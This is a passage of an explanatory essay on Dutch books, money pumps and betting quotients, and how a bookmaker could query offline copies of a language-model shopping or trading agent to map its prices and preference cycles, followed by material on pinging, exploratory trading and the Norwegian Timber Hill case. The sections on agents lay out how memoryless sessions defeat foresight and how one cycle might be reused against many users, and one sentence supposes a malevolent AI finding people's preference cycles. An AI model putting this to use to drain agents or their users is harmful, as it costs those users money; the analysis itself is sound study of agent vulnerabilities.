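# Mapping an AI agent's betting quotients and preference inconsistencies by querying offline copies

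## Betting quotients, Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting holdings with less money. In arguments about rationality, philosophers and economists use both to claim that probabilities or preferences must be flawed if they expose someone to a certain loss. Both arguments need someone on the other side of the deal, traditionally a bookmaker, and the standard examples assume that this person already knows the agent's prices and preferences.

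An AI agent that shops, trades or bets for a user also has prices at which it will deal and options it will pick over others. People can often copy such an agent, or call the model behind it, and question it before any money changes hands. They could therefore try to collect the knowledge that the thought experiments assume the bookmaker already has.

### Betting quotients

A bet on an event with stake S pays S if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. An agent's betting quotient q for the event is the price, as a fraction of the stake, at which the agent will either buy or sell that bet. A buyer pays qS up front, so the buyer's net payoff is S(1 − q) if the event occurs and −qS if it does not. For example, an agent with a quotient of 0.6 for rain buys a bet with a stake of 10 for 6, and ends up 4 ahead if it rains and 6 behind if it does not. Selling is the same bet with a negative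 S. At S = −10, the agent collects 6 and pays 10 if it rains, so it ends up 4 behind if it rains and 6 ahead if it does not.

The most important words in this definition are "either buy or sell", because an agent has a reason to state its real valuation only if it doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies has the agent name q before the other party chooses the stake, including its sign. An agent who knew it would be buying would name a number below its real valuation, and one who knew it would be selling would name a number above it. Gillies compares this with asking a share dealer what BP stock is worth. The dealer lowers the figure if told that the customer wants to sell and raises it if told that the customer wants to buy.

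Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently arrived at this way of measuring belief in the late 1920s. Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and remarked that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". A bookmaker can apply this measure to a program without deciding whether the program believes anything, because a price at which it will both buy and sell a bet is enough.

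Real traders only approximate the definition, since, as Gillies concedes, share dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. The stake must be small relative to the agent's wealth, or caution distorts the price, but large enough for the agent to take the question seriously. The method does work roughly on people. De Finetti had his students post betting quotients on Italian football matches and also invited the porter, who nearly always did best.

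### Dutch books

Suppose an agent has a betting quotient of 0.6 for "rain tomorrow" and 0.5 for "no rain tomorrow". A bookmaker sells it both bets, each with a stake of 1. The agent pays 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Exactly one bet will win, so the agent receives 1.

| Agent's net payoff | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
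| Both together | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each bet looks fair to the agent on its own. The agent gives rain a probability of 0.6, so the first bet has a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.60, which averages to zero. The second bet also averages to zero at the agent's figure of 0.5 for no rain. The guaranteed loss appears only when the two bets are combined, and it grows with the stake, so at 1,000 a bet the agent would lose 100.

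Unlike an ordinary bet against someone who is wrong, the Dutch book in this example doesn't require the bookmaker to have an opinion about the weather. An agent in a desert that prices rain at 0.9 and no rain at 0.1 will probably lose money to anyone who knows the climate, but if it rains, the bookmaker loses money.

Whether the agent loses depends on who buys the bets as well as on the quotients. If the two quotients were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have to buy both bets from the agent to guarantee a profit, paying 0.90 for a certain return of 1. If the bookmaker bought both at the original prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent would be guaranteed a gain of 0.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a "Czech book", and uses it to question whether the mere possibility of a sure loss shows that anyone is irrational.

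An agent is coherent if its betting quotients allow no Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's quotients break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. The rules are that every quotient is from 0 to 1, that something certain to be true has a quotient of 1, and that for two events that cannot both happen, the quotient for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate quotients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct the losing bets for a violation of each rule.

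The rule about sums is the one an agent can break without its being obvious. Say an agent prices "the home team wins" at 0.3, "the match is a draw" at 0.3, and "the home team wins or draws" at 0.5. The bookmaker sells it the two separate bets for 0.60 and buys the combined bet from it for 0.50. If the home team wins or draws, the bookmaker pays out 1 and collects 1. If the home team loses, no bet pays. The bookmaker keeps 0.10 every time. Any one of these prices is unremarkable, and so is any pair of them, so the flaw shows only to someone who has collected all three. (With more than a handful of statements, a bookmaker can hand the search for the right combination to a standard optimisation method, linear programming.)

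Ramsey and de Finetti share the credit for the theorem. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, a year after his death, and it mentions the possibility of making a book against an incoherent person only in passing. De Finetti published first, in 1930, and gave a fuller treatment in *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937), on which Gillies bases his own account.

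The converse theorem is that if an agent's quotients obey the rules of probability, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees it a loss. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved a version in 1955, for finite numbers of bets. A bookmaker who finds that an agent's quotients are coherent can therefore stop looking for a Dutch book among them, though there may be other ways to profit from the agent.

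In these theorems, a "sure loss" is a loss that follows if the agent places the bets and the parties settle them. The agent can decline the bets or quote separate buying and selling prices, as Gillies's share dealers do. If the agent in the rain example would pay at most 0.55 for the bet on rain and at most 0.45 for the bet on no rain, the bookmaker could collect at most 1.00 for a pair of bets that pays out 1, and so would make no profit. A Dutch book can also be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions cases in which making a book against someone would require knowing a very complicated logical truth, and an agent with such a flaw may never meet anyone able to exploit it.

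### Money pumps

Dutch books concern probabilities. The corresponding idea for preferences starts from a preference cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For software, "prefers A to B" need only mean that it picks A when offered a choice between them.

Suppose the agent holds A and would pay somewhat more than 1 for any swap to an option it prefers. The bookmaker offers C in exchange for A and a payment of 1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The bookmaker then offers B in exchange for C and another 1, and finally A in exchange for B and a third 1. The agent accepts both offers. It now holds A again but is 3 poorer, and the bookmaker can repeat the cycle.

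Cycles like this can arise even when no single choice looks foolish. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes several sources of them, including a rule that an ordinary shopper might follow, which is to compare options on three criteria and take whichever is better on at least two. Suppose the criteria are price, quality and delivery time. Option A ranks first, second and third on them, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B on price and quality, B beats C on price and delivery, and C beats A on quality and delivery.

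Gustafsson opens with the first published money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described in 1955. In his retelling, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap among three job contracts, until the professor has the original contract back and has lost $60.

Whether such stories prove that cyclic preferences are irrational is disputed. The main objection is that an agent with foresight can avoid repeated losses. Suppose the agent in the A, B, C example knows from the start that three swaps are coming and reasons backwards from the last one. If it holds B, it will pay 1 for A, so accepting the second swap would leave it with A after paying 3 in total. Refusing the second swap would leave it with C after paying only 1. It prefers C to A even at equal cost, so it will refuse. The first swap is therefore a choice between keeping A and ending up with C for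 a payment of 1, and the agent takes C. It pays only once, for something it wanted.

A blunter form of the reply is to refuse to trade. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick as saying that someone who sees what is in store can reject the offer, or refuse to pay for any further deals.

Defenders of the argument have responded by redesigning the pump. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, grants that foresight defeats the standard version, but it fails against one he had published the year before. In that version the bookmaker repeats any offer the agent turns down, up to three offers in all. Refusing the first swap no longer secures A, because the agent can predict that it would accept the next two and finish with B, having paid 2. If it accepts all three, it finishes with A, having paid 3. It would pay more than 1 to have A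 rather than B, so it accepts all three. Dougherty objects that this reasoning requires the agent to trust its own later choices even after it has made a mistake. He offers a different pump, in which the agent starts with one of each good and each swap is an improvement regardless of what it does about the other swaps. His pump works only on agents whose ranking of the goods stays the same however much of each they hold.

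Gustafsson has a neater money pump, in which the agent pays before any swap takes place. The bookmaker asks for a small fee to make no offers and let the agent keep A. If the agent declines, the bookmaker offers B for A, and if the agent declines that too, C for A. The agent would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept the offer of B, since it prefers B to C. Declining the fee thus means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A minus a small fee to B. The agent therefore pays to keep what it already had, even though it knows the whole arrangement in advance.

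Much of this dispute depends on a condition that a bookmaker who only wants money can ignore. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the entire set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality. A real bookmaker has no reason to announce the third swap before the first. The standard pump may therefore work in practice against an agent that considers each offer on its own, even though nearly everyone in the debate regards it as philosophically weak. Refusal is the more serious obstacle, since the bookmaker makes no more money once the agent stops trading, whatever its reason.

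### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that continues a given text piece by piece. A language-model agent consists of such a model and software that gives it written instructions and a list of actions it may request, such as searching a shop's catalogue or placing an order. The software carries out the requests, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again until the task is finished. The amount the agent will pay for something depends on the model, its instructions and the text it has been given at that moment. No one has written down its betting quotients, and its developers may know them no better than outsiders do.

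Black-box access means being able to send a system inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internals. Companies that sell the use of their models over the internet give this access to anyone with an account but keep the weights, the numbers set by training, private. This restriction limits a bookmaker less than it might seem to, because the theorems above concern only prices and choices, which are outputs.

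Using a model does not ordinarily change its weights, so the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Within a session, the agent appears to remember because the software feeds the earlier text back in at every step. Many products also store that text as notes, summaries or records of past purchases, and insert some of it at the start of the next session. Otherwise, each new session starts from the same point.

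Because each session starts from the same state with no memory of earlier ones, a questioner can repeat a question any number of times without earlier questions affecting the answer. The lack of memory also weakens the reply that foresight protects an agent from money pumps. An agent needs to see the whole series of swaps to use foresight, and one that meets each swap in a separate session, with no record of the others, sees only one. An agent is better protected if its software keeps a ledger or its user reads the bank statement.

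By the Dutch book theorem, a losing set of bets exists for every incoherent agent, and a preference cycle is enough to run the standard money pump on an agent that takes offers one at a time. But the bookmaker still has to find the inconsistent prices or the options that form a cycle. In Gustafsson's story, the dean knows the professor's preferences because "a little birdie told me". The question is how much a bookmaker can learn about an agent's prices and preferences by repeatedly querying a copy of it.

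## What a bookmaker must know to exploit an agent

In the rain example, the bookmaker knew the agent's two prices and nothing about the weather. Writers on Dutch books require the bookmaker to know the agent's prices but no more about the world than the agent does. The bookmaker needs the prices to inflict a loss, and the loss shows something about the agent's rationality only if the bookmaker did not have better information.

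### Knowing the world and knowing the agent

*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) explains why Dutch book arguments limit what the bookmaker knows about the world. They require "a clever bookie who doesn't know more than the agent herself", because someone who has seen a coin land heads can profit by buying bets on heads from someone who hasn't, however rational the seller is.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, think the bookmaker should have the same evidence as the agent, rather than the same knowledge. If the agent is looking at the coin but hasn't adjusted its probability, they see nothing unfair in the bookmaker looking too. They also want the bookmaker to share the agent's computational limits, since losing to someone who can solve problems the agent can't is not a sign of irrationality.

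A bookmaker who only wants money can ignore all of this, because better information and a faster computer just make the work easier. But the bookmaker must still know about the agent. Christensen (1996) notes the common complaint against Dutch book arguments that no clever bookies know our degrees of belief and can force us to bet with them.

De Finetti's set-up avoids the complaint by stipulating that the agent must announce its betting quotient before the other party chooses the stake, so the bookmaker doesn't have to discover it. Zollman and Dorst call this the sportsbook version. The agent posts a price for every event on a board and cannot enter "I don't know", and the bookmaker buys or sells at whichever prices look useful.

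They also stipulate that the posted prices are the agent's real probabilities. Otherwise, an agent that gave 0.75 to heads and 0.75 to tails could divide each by their sum and post 0.5 and 0.5. If the bookmaker sold the agent a bet on each outcome that pays 1 if it wins, the bookmaker would make 0.50 at the original prices and nothing at the corrected ones. Philosophers regard this correction as a dodge if the agent makes it only when a bookmaker is around, but in practice it still prevents the loss. A bookmaker therefore needs to know the prices at which the agent will actually deal, after any correction that its instructions or software apply.

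Rabinowicz observes that if the bookmaker must know the agent's probabilities but may not know more than the agent, then the agent must know its own probabilities. He admits that this is doubtful even for people and sets the problem aside. It is at least as doubtful for a language-model agent, since someone who has asked a copy a thousand questions may know the agent's prices better than the agent or its user does. By the philosophers' standard, a bookmaker who profited from this knowledge would not have shown that the agent is irrational, but the agent would still have lost money.

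### Bets spread over time

An agent whose prices are coherent each day can still lose money because of how those prices change between days. The philosopher David Lewis found a strategy for exploiting this, and Paul Teller publicised it in 1973, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016).

The strategy works against agents that do not update by conditioning, a rule for changing probabilities when news arrives. Before the news, the agent has a quotient for "the flight is late, given that it snows", which is its price for a bet on a late flight that is refunded if it does not snow. If the agent conditions, it adopts that same figure as its quotient for a late flight when it learns that it has snowed.

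Suppose an agent gives snow a probability of 1/5 and a late flight, given snow, a probability of 3/4. When it learns that it has snowed, however, it gives a late flight a probability of only 1/2. The bookmaker sells the agent two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if it snows. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if it snows and the flight is late, with a refund if it doesn't snow. If it snows, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for 10, which is all the agent now thinks it is worth.

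| Agent's net payoff | It snows | It does not snow |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on snow, bought for 1 | +4 | −1 |
| Bet on late flight, bought for 15, sold back for 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Both together | −1 | −1 |

Christensen (1991) used these figures in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* for a related fault, in which an agent expects its own later probability to be too low, and Rabinowicz retells the example. In general, let p be the probability of the news, r the agent's quotient for the event given the news, and s the lower quotient it will actually adopt. For each unit staked on the event, the bookmaker also sells a bet on the news with a stake of r − s. The agent then loses p(r − s) whether or not the news arrives. In the example, the total loss is 1/5 × 1/4 × 20 = 1.

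The bookmaker has to know s, or at least an upper limit on it, before selling anything, because s determines the direction and size of the first bets. If the agent had moved up to 0.9 on hearing of snow, the bookmaker would have had to pay 18 to buy back a bet sold for 15, and would have lost 7 in all. Even a move in the expected direction, to 0.6, would have cost the bookmaker 1 if it snowed. A bookmaker who knows only that the agent will end up at 1/2 or lower can run the strategy safely.

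Zollman and Dorst make this foreknowledge part of the definition. Both parties must be able to tell in advance what the agent's prices would be in each possible case. If a neurosurgeon secretly tampers with the agent's brain overnight, the bookmaker may profit, but this doesn't count as a sure loss because nobody could have foreseen it.

Knowing the updating rule can even tell the bookmaker something about the world. In one of Zollman and Dorst's examples, an agent will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Today, the bookmaker buys ten tickets from the agent for $5, each paying $1 on heads. Tomorrow, without having seen the coin, the bookmaker offers to sell one ticket back for $0.99. If the agent accepts, the coin landed heads, and the other nine tickets pay $9. If it refuses, the coin landed tails, and the agent will pay $10 for twenty worthless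 tickets. The bookmaker makes about $5 either way. (An agent that drew the same conclusion from its own refusal would escape.)

An agent that foresees Lewis's strategy could refuse the first two bets. Rabinowicz reports the philosopher Brian Skyrms's reply that the bookmaker can persist and offer to buy the bet on the late flight for 10 whatever the agent did earlier. By its present figures, the agent already expects to lose 5 on that sale if it snows, which is an average loss of 1. Taking the first two bets turns this average loss into a certain loss of 1, so the agent prefers to take them if the bookmaker makes each slightly more favorable. This works against an agent with foresight only if it decides on each offer as it comes. An agent that can settle on one plan for all three offers, and stick to it, refuses them all.

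### Seven things to find out

Together, the one-day Dutch book, Lewis's strategy and the money pump require the bookmaker to know seven things about an agent, all of which are hard to learn about a human being.

1. Which events or goods the agent will trade, and on which side. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* has the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. Every Dutch book against him involves his selling a bet on the second claim, so if he will only buy, he is safe. An agent with permission to shop but not to sell has the same protection. Most people never bet on most things, and a bookmaker finds out where someone draws the line only by making offers.

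2. Its betting quotients, or the prices it will pay for swaps. People seldom have a figure ready, and those who do may shade it, as Gillies's share dealer does.

3. Where the prices or preferences conflict. Each answer may be perfectly sensible, so the bookmaker has to collect many from the same person. Ten goods make 45 pairs. Someone who has to choose between all of them may get bored, or remember earlier answers and tidy the later ones to match.

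4. How it updates. A person can learn a given piece of news only once. To find out what the same person would have done had the news been different, the bookmaker has to ask a hypothetical question, and people can be wrong about themselves.

5. Its present holdings and instructions. In Gustafsson's story, the dean has to know which contract the professor holds, because the offer to swap A for C means nothing to somebody who has B. An agent acting for somebody else may also have a budget or a list of forbidden purchases. People usually keep such things private, and a buyer with a spending limit has a good reason to.

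6. The stakes it accepts. Rabinowicz cites a passage in which Immanuel Kant remarks that a man may be ready to bet one ducat on his opinion and balk at ten. Since a bookmaker's guaranteed profit grows with the stake, this determines whether the scheme is worth running. Hypothetical bets are no help, because it costs nothing to say yes to one, so the bookmaker has to put up real money.

7. Whether it will notice. Rabinowicz argues that an agent that can do the mathematics and would rather be richer than poorer is exploitable only if it decides on each offer separately. The bookmaker therefore needs to know whether the agent looks at the bets together, keeps a record, or stops after the first loss. Testing this on a person tends to put the person on guard.

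Much of the difficulty in learning people's betting quotients and preferences is that questioning changes or alerts them, whereas an AI agent is unaffected when someone questions an offline copy of it.

Catonini and Lanzani argue in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* that a bookmaker doesn't need to know an agent's beliefs, because the bookmaker can find a Dutch book the agent will accept by trial and error. They add that an investor in a financial market might choose a losing combination of assets without anyone's help. They are right, but trial and error with real bets is risky. A bookmaker who sells the agent a bet on rain and then finds that it won't buy the bet on no rain could lose money if it rains.

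The bookmaker's risk grows with the number of bets. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes 1,000 events, exactly one of which will happen, and an agent that gives each a probability of 1/1,001. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit by buying all 1,000 bets from the agent. If the agent is 99% likely to honour each price, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 sales go through is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A bookmaker with 990 of the bets will probably profit, but will lose everything it paid if one of the missing ten events happens. So when the profit depends on many bets, it isn't enough to know the agent's prices roughly, or to know that it usually honours them.

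### Exploiters in markets

Economists have modelled traders who have this knowledge. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, starts with a person who believes that eating an apple will save their life and so values one at $10,000,000. The mistake costs nothing in a competitive market, where apples have one price for everybody. But if the person believes that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows about this belief, the mistake becomes very expensive.

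His main example is a consumer who will receive 3 units of food today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Today the consumer values a plan at ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts eaten on each day, so tomorrow and the day after count equally. Tomorrow the consumer will value what remains at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so the last day will count half as much as the day before it. The consumer doesn't foresee this change.

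A trader who does foresee it offers to swap (3, 2, 1) for (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), which the consumer finds just as good and accepts. The next day, the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and the consumer is again just willing to accept. The consumer finishes with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), less food on every day than at the start, and the trader keeps about 0.33 units. To set these offers, the trader needed to know the consumer's holdings, valuations and future change of mind, the second, fourth and fifth items in the list. If the consumer also foresees the change, the trader's best offer is (3, 2, 1), which gains the trader nothing.

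Competition also removes the profit. When several traders compete for the same consumer, Laibson's figures for the two trades become (3, 1.5, 1.5) and then (3, 2, 1), and the consumer ends up with the original food. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what the consumer started with. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, and for any preferences that can be written as a sum over separate periods. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

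If anyone can query the model behind an agent, rival bookmakers can learn the same prices and compete away the profit by offering the agent better terms. However, the theorem applies to markets where the agent sees the rival offers. An agent negotiating with a single seller is closer to the consumer who faces one trader.

Some exploiters don't need to know anything about particular individuals. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by looking at someone who already has one, and buy if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs 10 and pays 15 half the time. Half of these people will happen to look at a winner and buy, losing 2.50 each on average. The seller needs to know only that customers choose this way. This is not a Dutch book, because any one buyer may win. Rubinstein and Spiegler also show that a market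 can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value.

Real firms also seem to sort customers into types. Laibson cites research by Ru and Schoar, who found that American credit card issuers sent less educated customers offers with low introductory rates and much higher late fees.

### The cost of finding a cycle

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a question on an internet forum, describes months of on-and-off, failed attempts to think of a real money pump, even though experiments show that people do have preference cycles. One reply is that pumping is a contest of computing power, in which the exploiter tries to find where the victim's preferences depart from a consistent ranking while the victim tries to notice the problem and repair it. The exploiter can therefore take the victim around the cycle only a few times, and the pump is worth running only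 if those rounds bring in more than it cost to find the cycle. If a dean can take $60 from a professor twice before the professor catches on, the dean can spend up to $120 on finding out the professor's preferences without losing money.

The reply is a conjecture without measurements, and it leaves open which side has the easier task among humans. It suggests that a malevolent AI could find people's preference cycles faster than they could fix them. When the victim is an AI agent, the bookmaker can search a copy, and the agent's side has no chance to notice until real trades begin. The bookmaker may also be able to use the results of one search against many victims. A cycle in one professor's preferences can be exploited for a few rounds with that professor, but a cycle in a widely used model might work once on each of its users, provided that their different instructions do not remove it.

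## How traders probe algorithms on live markets

Programs send many of the orders on stock and futures exchanges, and their owners keep the code private. A trader who wants to know how one of these programs will respond has to send a real order and see what happens.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The highest price a buyer in the book will pay is the best bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader who wants to trade immediately buys at the best ask or sells at the best bid, accepting a worse price in exchange for speed. Traders call such an order aggressive and an order that waits in the book passive.

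### Pinging

If a fund displays its whole order for a large number of shares, the price is likely to rise before it has finished buying. Many funds therefore use hidden orders, which an exchange or a private venue called a dark pool holds without displaying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that venues that do not display their orders handled about a quarter of US share trading in September 2009.

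A trader can search for hidden orders by sending an immediate-or-cancel order, which the venue fills at once if anyone is willing to trade at that price and otherwise cancels. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) calls orders used this way "pinging" orders.

Suppose that the best bid for a share is $20.00, the best ask is $20.06, and a fund has a hidden order to buy 50,000 shares at up to $20.04. A trader offers to sell 100 shares at $20.05, and the venue cancels the order. The trader then offers them at $20.04 and sells them. From these two responses, the trader learns that there is a hidden buyer and learns its reservation price, the most it will pay, to within a cent.

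The cancelled order cost the trader nothing, but the successful one sold 100 shares that the trader must buy back. At the ask of $20.06, it loses $2 plus fees. The sale also didn't reveal the size of the hidden order, which might have been for 100 shares or 50,000. The trader can find out only by selling more shares, which it must also buy back.

Pinging has other names, most of them more critical. Scopino (2015), writing on futures markets, lists "HFT front running" (HFT is high-frequency trading) and "abusive liquidity detection" among them.

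### Trading ahead of large orders

A trader who has found a large buyer can buy before it does, which the SEC calls order anticipation. In the example, the trader might buy 5,000 shares at $20.06. If the fund becomes impatient and raises its limit to $20.10, the trader can sell to it and make $200. If the price starts to fall, the trader can sell to the fund at $20.04 and lose only $100, as long as the hidden order is still there. The SEC describes the fund's order as a free option because it in effect gives the trader a right to sell at $20.04 without paying for it.

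Ordinary investors also search for hidden orders, but the SEC distinguishes them from traders who anticipate orders by what each does after finding one. An investor who wants to sell looks for a buyer and sells to it, which suits both. A trader who anticipates orders doesn't much care whether it finds a buyer or a seller, because it will trade in the same direction first and make the price worse for whoever it found.

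Funds try to hide a large order by dividing it into many small ones and sending them over several hours, but a schedule that is too regular can reveal it. According to a summary in CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*, the economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara describe how fast traders exploit programs that trade by the clock. The traders check whether buying or selling dominates at the start of each minute, infer which side the large order is on, and trade ahead of the rest of it.

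*Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) presents statistical evidence that fast traders anticipate other people's orders. Their aggressive purchases and sales come before those of other investors. The effect is stronger when other investors find it harder to disguise their orders, and some fast traders are consistently better at it. An earlier version, *Predictability in Order Flow* (Hirschey, 2012), put fast traders' share of trading on the NASDAQ exchange at about 40% in 2009. Hirschey attributes the effect to patterns in past trades and orders, so a trader might anticipate an order without pinging anyone.

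Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, found that fast traders at first trade against a large order, selling to a fund that is buying. Later they change direction and buy alongside the funds with the best information. Until then, they reduce the fund's trading costs. According to FindKnowDo's *Study Considers Effect of High-Frequency Trading on Large Institutional Orders*, the change comes a few hours into the order, and the study covered orders by four large institutions in Swedish shares from 2011 to 2013.

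### Exploratory trading

Clark-Joseph's *Exploratory Trading* (2012) provides the best evidence that traders pay to test a market. It uses the US futures regulator's records from 17 September to 1 November 2010, which identify the account behind every order for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Clark-Joseph classed 30 of the 41,778 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded very large volumes and held almost nothing at the end of the day. These 30 accounts took part in 46.7% of all trading.

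The spread on the E-mini is almost always one tick, the smallest step in price, worth $12.50 a contract. An aggressive order breaks even if the price moves in the trader's favour by half a tick, $6.25, plus 10 to 16 cents in fees. Eight of the 30 accounts averaged a favourable move of $7.65 a contract, more than enough to break even. But all eight lost money on their smallest orders. Orders for 20 contracts or fewer made up 61% of their aggressive orders and less than 5% of the volume, and cost each account about $7,150 a day. The average account made about $99,000 a day overall.

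More than half of the small orders moved the account further from a zero holding, and the smallest of these also lost money. The innocent explanation that the accounts were paying to get rid of unwanted contracts doesn't fit these orders.

Clark-Joseph thinks the small orders were tests. In this market, it is easy to predict whether the next aggressive order will be a purchase or a sale, because a purchase is followed by another purchase about 75% of the time, but it is difficult to predict how the passive orders will respond. A run of purchases hardly moves the price if new sellers replace those who have just sold, but raises it if sellers withdraw. A trader can find out which is happening by buying a few contracts and watching the order book.

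He puts this into a model with prices measured in ticks. Let v be the probability that a run of buying or selling is coming, and u the probability that passive traders will withdraw. The price moves by one tick only if both happen. Each contract costs α to trade, and the trader can trade up to N contracts. If u is less than α, it isn't worth trading ahead of a run without knowing what the passive traders will do, since the average gain of u doesn't cover the cost. A trader who first buys one contract as a test pays α. It then trades N contracts only if both conditions hold, which has a probability of vu, and makes 1 − α on each. The expected gain from testing is therefore

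Nvu(1 − α) − α.

For example, if v is 0.5, u is 0.4 and α is 0.6, testing is worthwhile when N is at least 8. With N at 100, the expected gain is 7.4 ticks, or $92.50.

A trader that sends a test order learns more from the market's response than other traders do, even though everyone can see the order book. It knows why it sent the order, while other traders can't tell which orders are tests because the E-mini market is anonymous. Clark-Joseph compares this to a traffic light that turns green as a car arrives. A pedestrian can't tell whether the car triggered the light or arrived in step with a series of timed lights. A driver who has just pulled out of a parking space knows that her arrival had nothing to do with the timing, so she learns more from the same event.

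The data fit this explanation. Changes in the book after an account's own small orders helped to explain the profits on its later large orders, but explained little or nothing more about other traders' profits. It is less clear that the tests paid for themselves. The extra profit that Clark-Joseph could directly attribute to them was 33% of their losses when he counted only one-contract orders as tests, and about 5% when he counted orders of up to 20. These figures leave out the large trades that a bad test result prevented. To include those trades, he simulated a trading rule with and without the test results. The gains from using the results were about 15% greater than the cost of the tests, or more than a third greater with a stricter rule. But the simulation combined the tests of all eight accounts, which no single trader could have seen.

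### The Timber Hill case

Clark-Joseph's traders were testing the state of a whole market, while two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out how one program behaved (Finextra, *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*). They didn't know each other and found the same flaw independently.

The program belonged to Timber Hill, part of the US firm Interactive Brokers, and dealt in several rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. It acted as a market maker, always offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. When someone bought from it, it raised both prices, and when someone sold to it, it lowered both. The flaw was that it did this even when very few shares changed hands. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that this was "fairly obvious" and added, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

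According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the trader first bought many shares from the program, then made several small purchases to push its prices up, and finally sold everything back. The figures below are invented and assume that the program moves its prices by 1 krone after each trade.

| Trade | Price paid or received | Program's buying and selling prices afterwards |
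|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 99 and 101 |
| Trader buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Trader buys 10 | 102 | 101 and 103 |
| Trader buys 10 | 103 | 102 and 104 |
| Trader buys 10 | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Trader buys 10 | 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Trader sells 520 | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Trader sells 520 | 103 | 102 and 104 |

The trader pays 105,140 kroner for 1,040 shares and sells them for 107,640, a profit of 2,500. The program ends with the same shares and less money, so this is a money pump, though it doesn't require a preference cycle. As in Lewis's strategy against agents that do not update by conditioning, the exploiter profits from knowing in advance how the other side's prices will change.

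One of the men used the method, or its reverse, 42 times between November 2007 and March 2008, and made 243,000 kroner before commission. The other used it 30 times and made 156,442. They averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner each time, though they occasionally lost money. The method worked only in shares that few other people were trading, and they had to complete the sequence in a few minutes, before someone else interfered.

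In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. The Court of Appeal acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the men's conduct fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation. Their small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand, and the resulting prices were artificial, even if they lasted only minutes. The majority acquitted them, though "under doubt", because of an unwritten principle of Norwegian law that courts don't punish conduct that a statute covers but that legislators didn't mean to make criminal. They pointed out that the men had traded openly and given no false information, that they were small traders who could do little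 harm to the market, and that many professionals considered their conduct acceptable. They also thought that the men had helped to remove an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. A firm may decide that losing some money to people who figure out its trading program is cheaper than perfecting it, and the majority were reluctant to use criminal law against those people.

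The two dissenting judges answered that a human dealer would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the program carried on for months because nobody responsible for it saw them. In their view, the men traded only to profit from prices they had distorted, and should have reported the flaw to the regulator.

### The line between probing and spoofing

According to Norway's Supreme Court, the small purchases differed from ordinary speculation because they were meant to move the price, not to profit from a movement that might happen anyway. The few trades Larsen used to learn how the program behaved don't raise the same problem.

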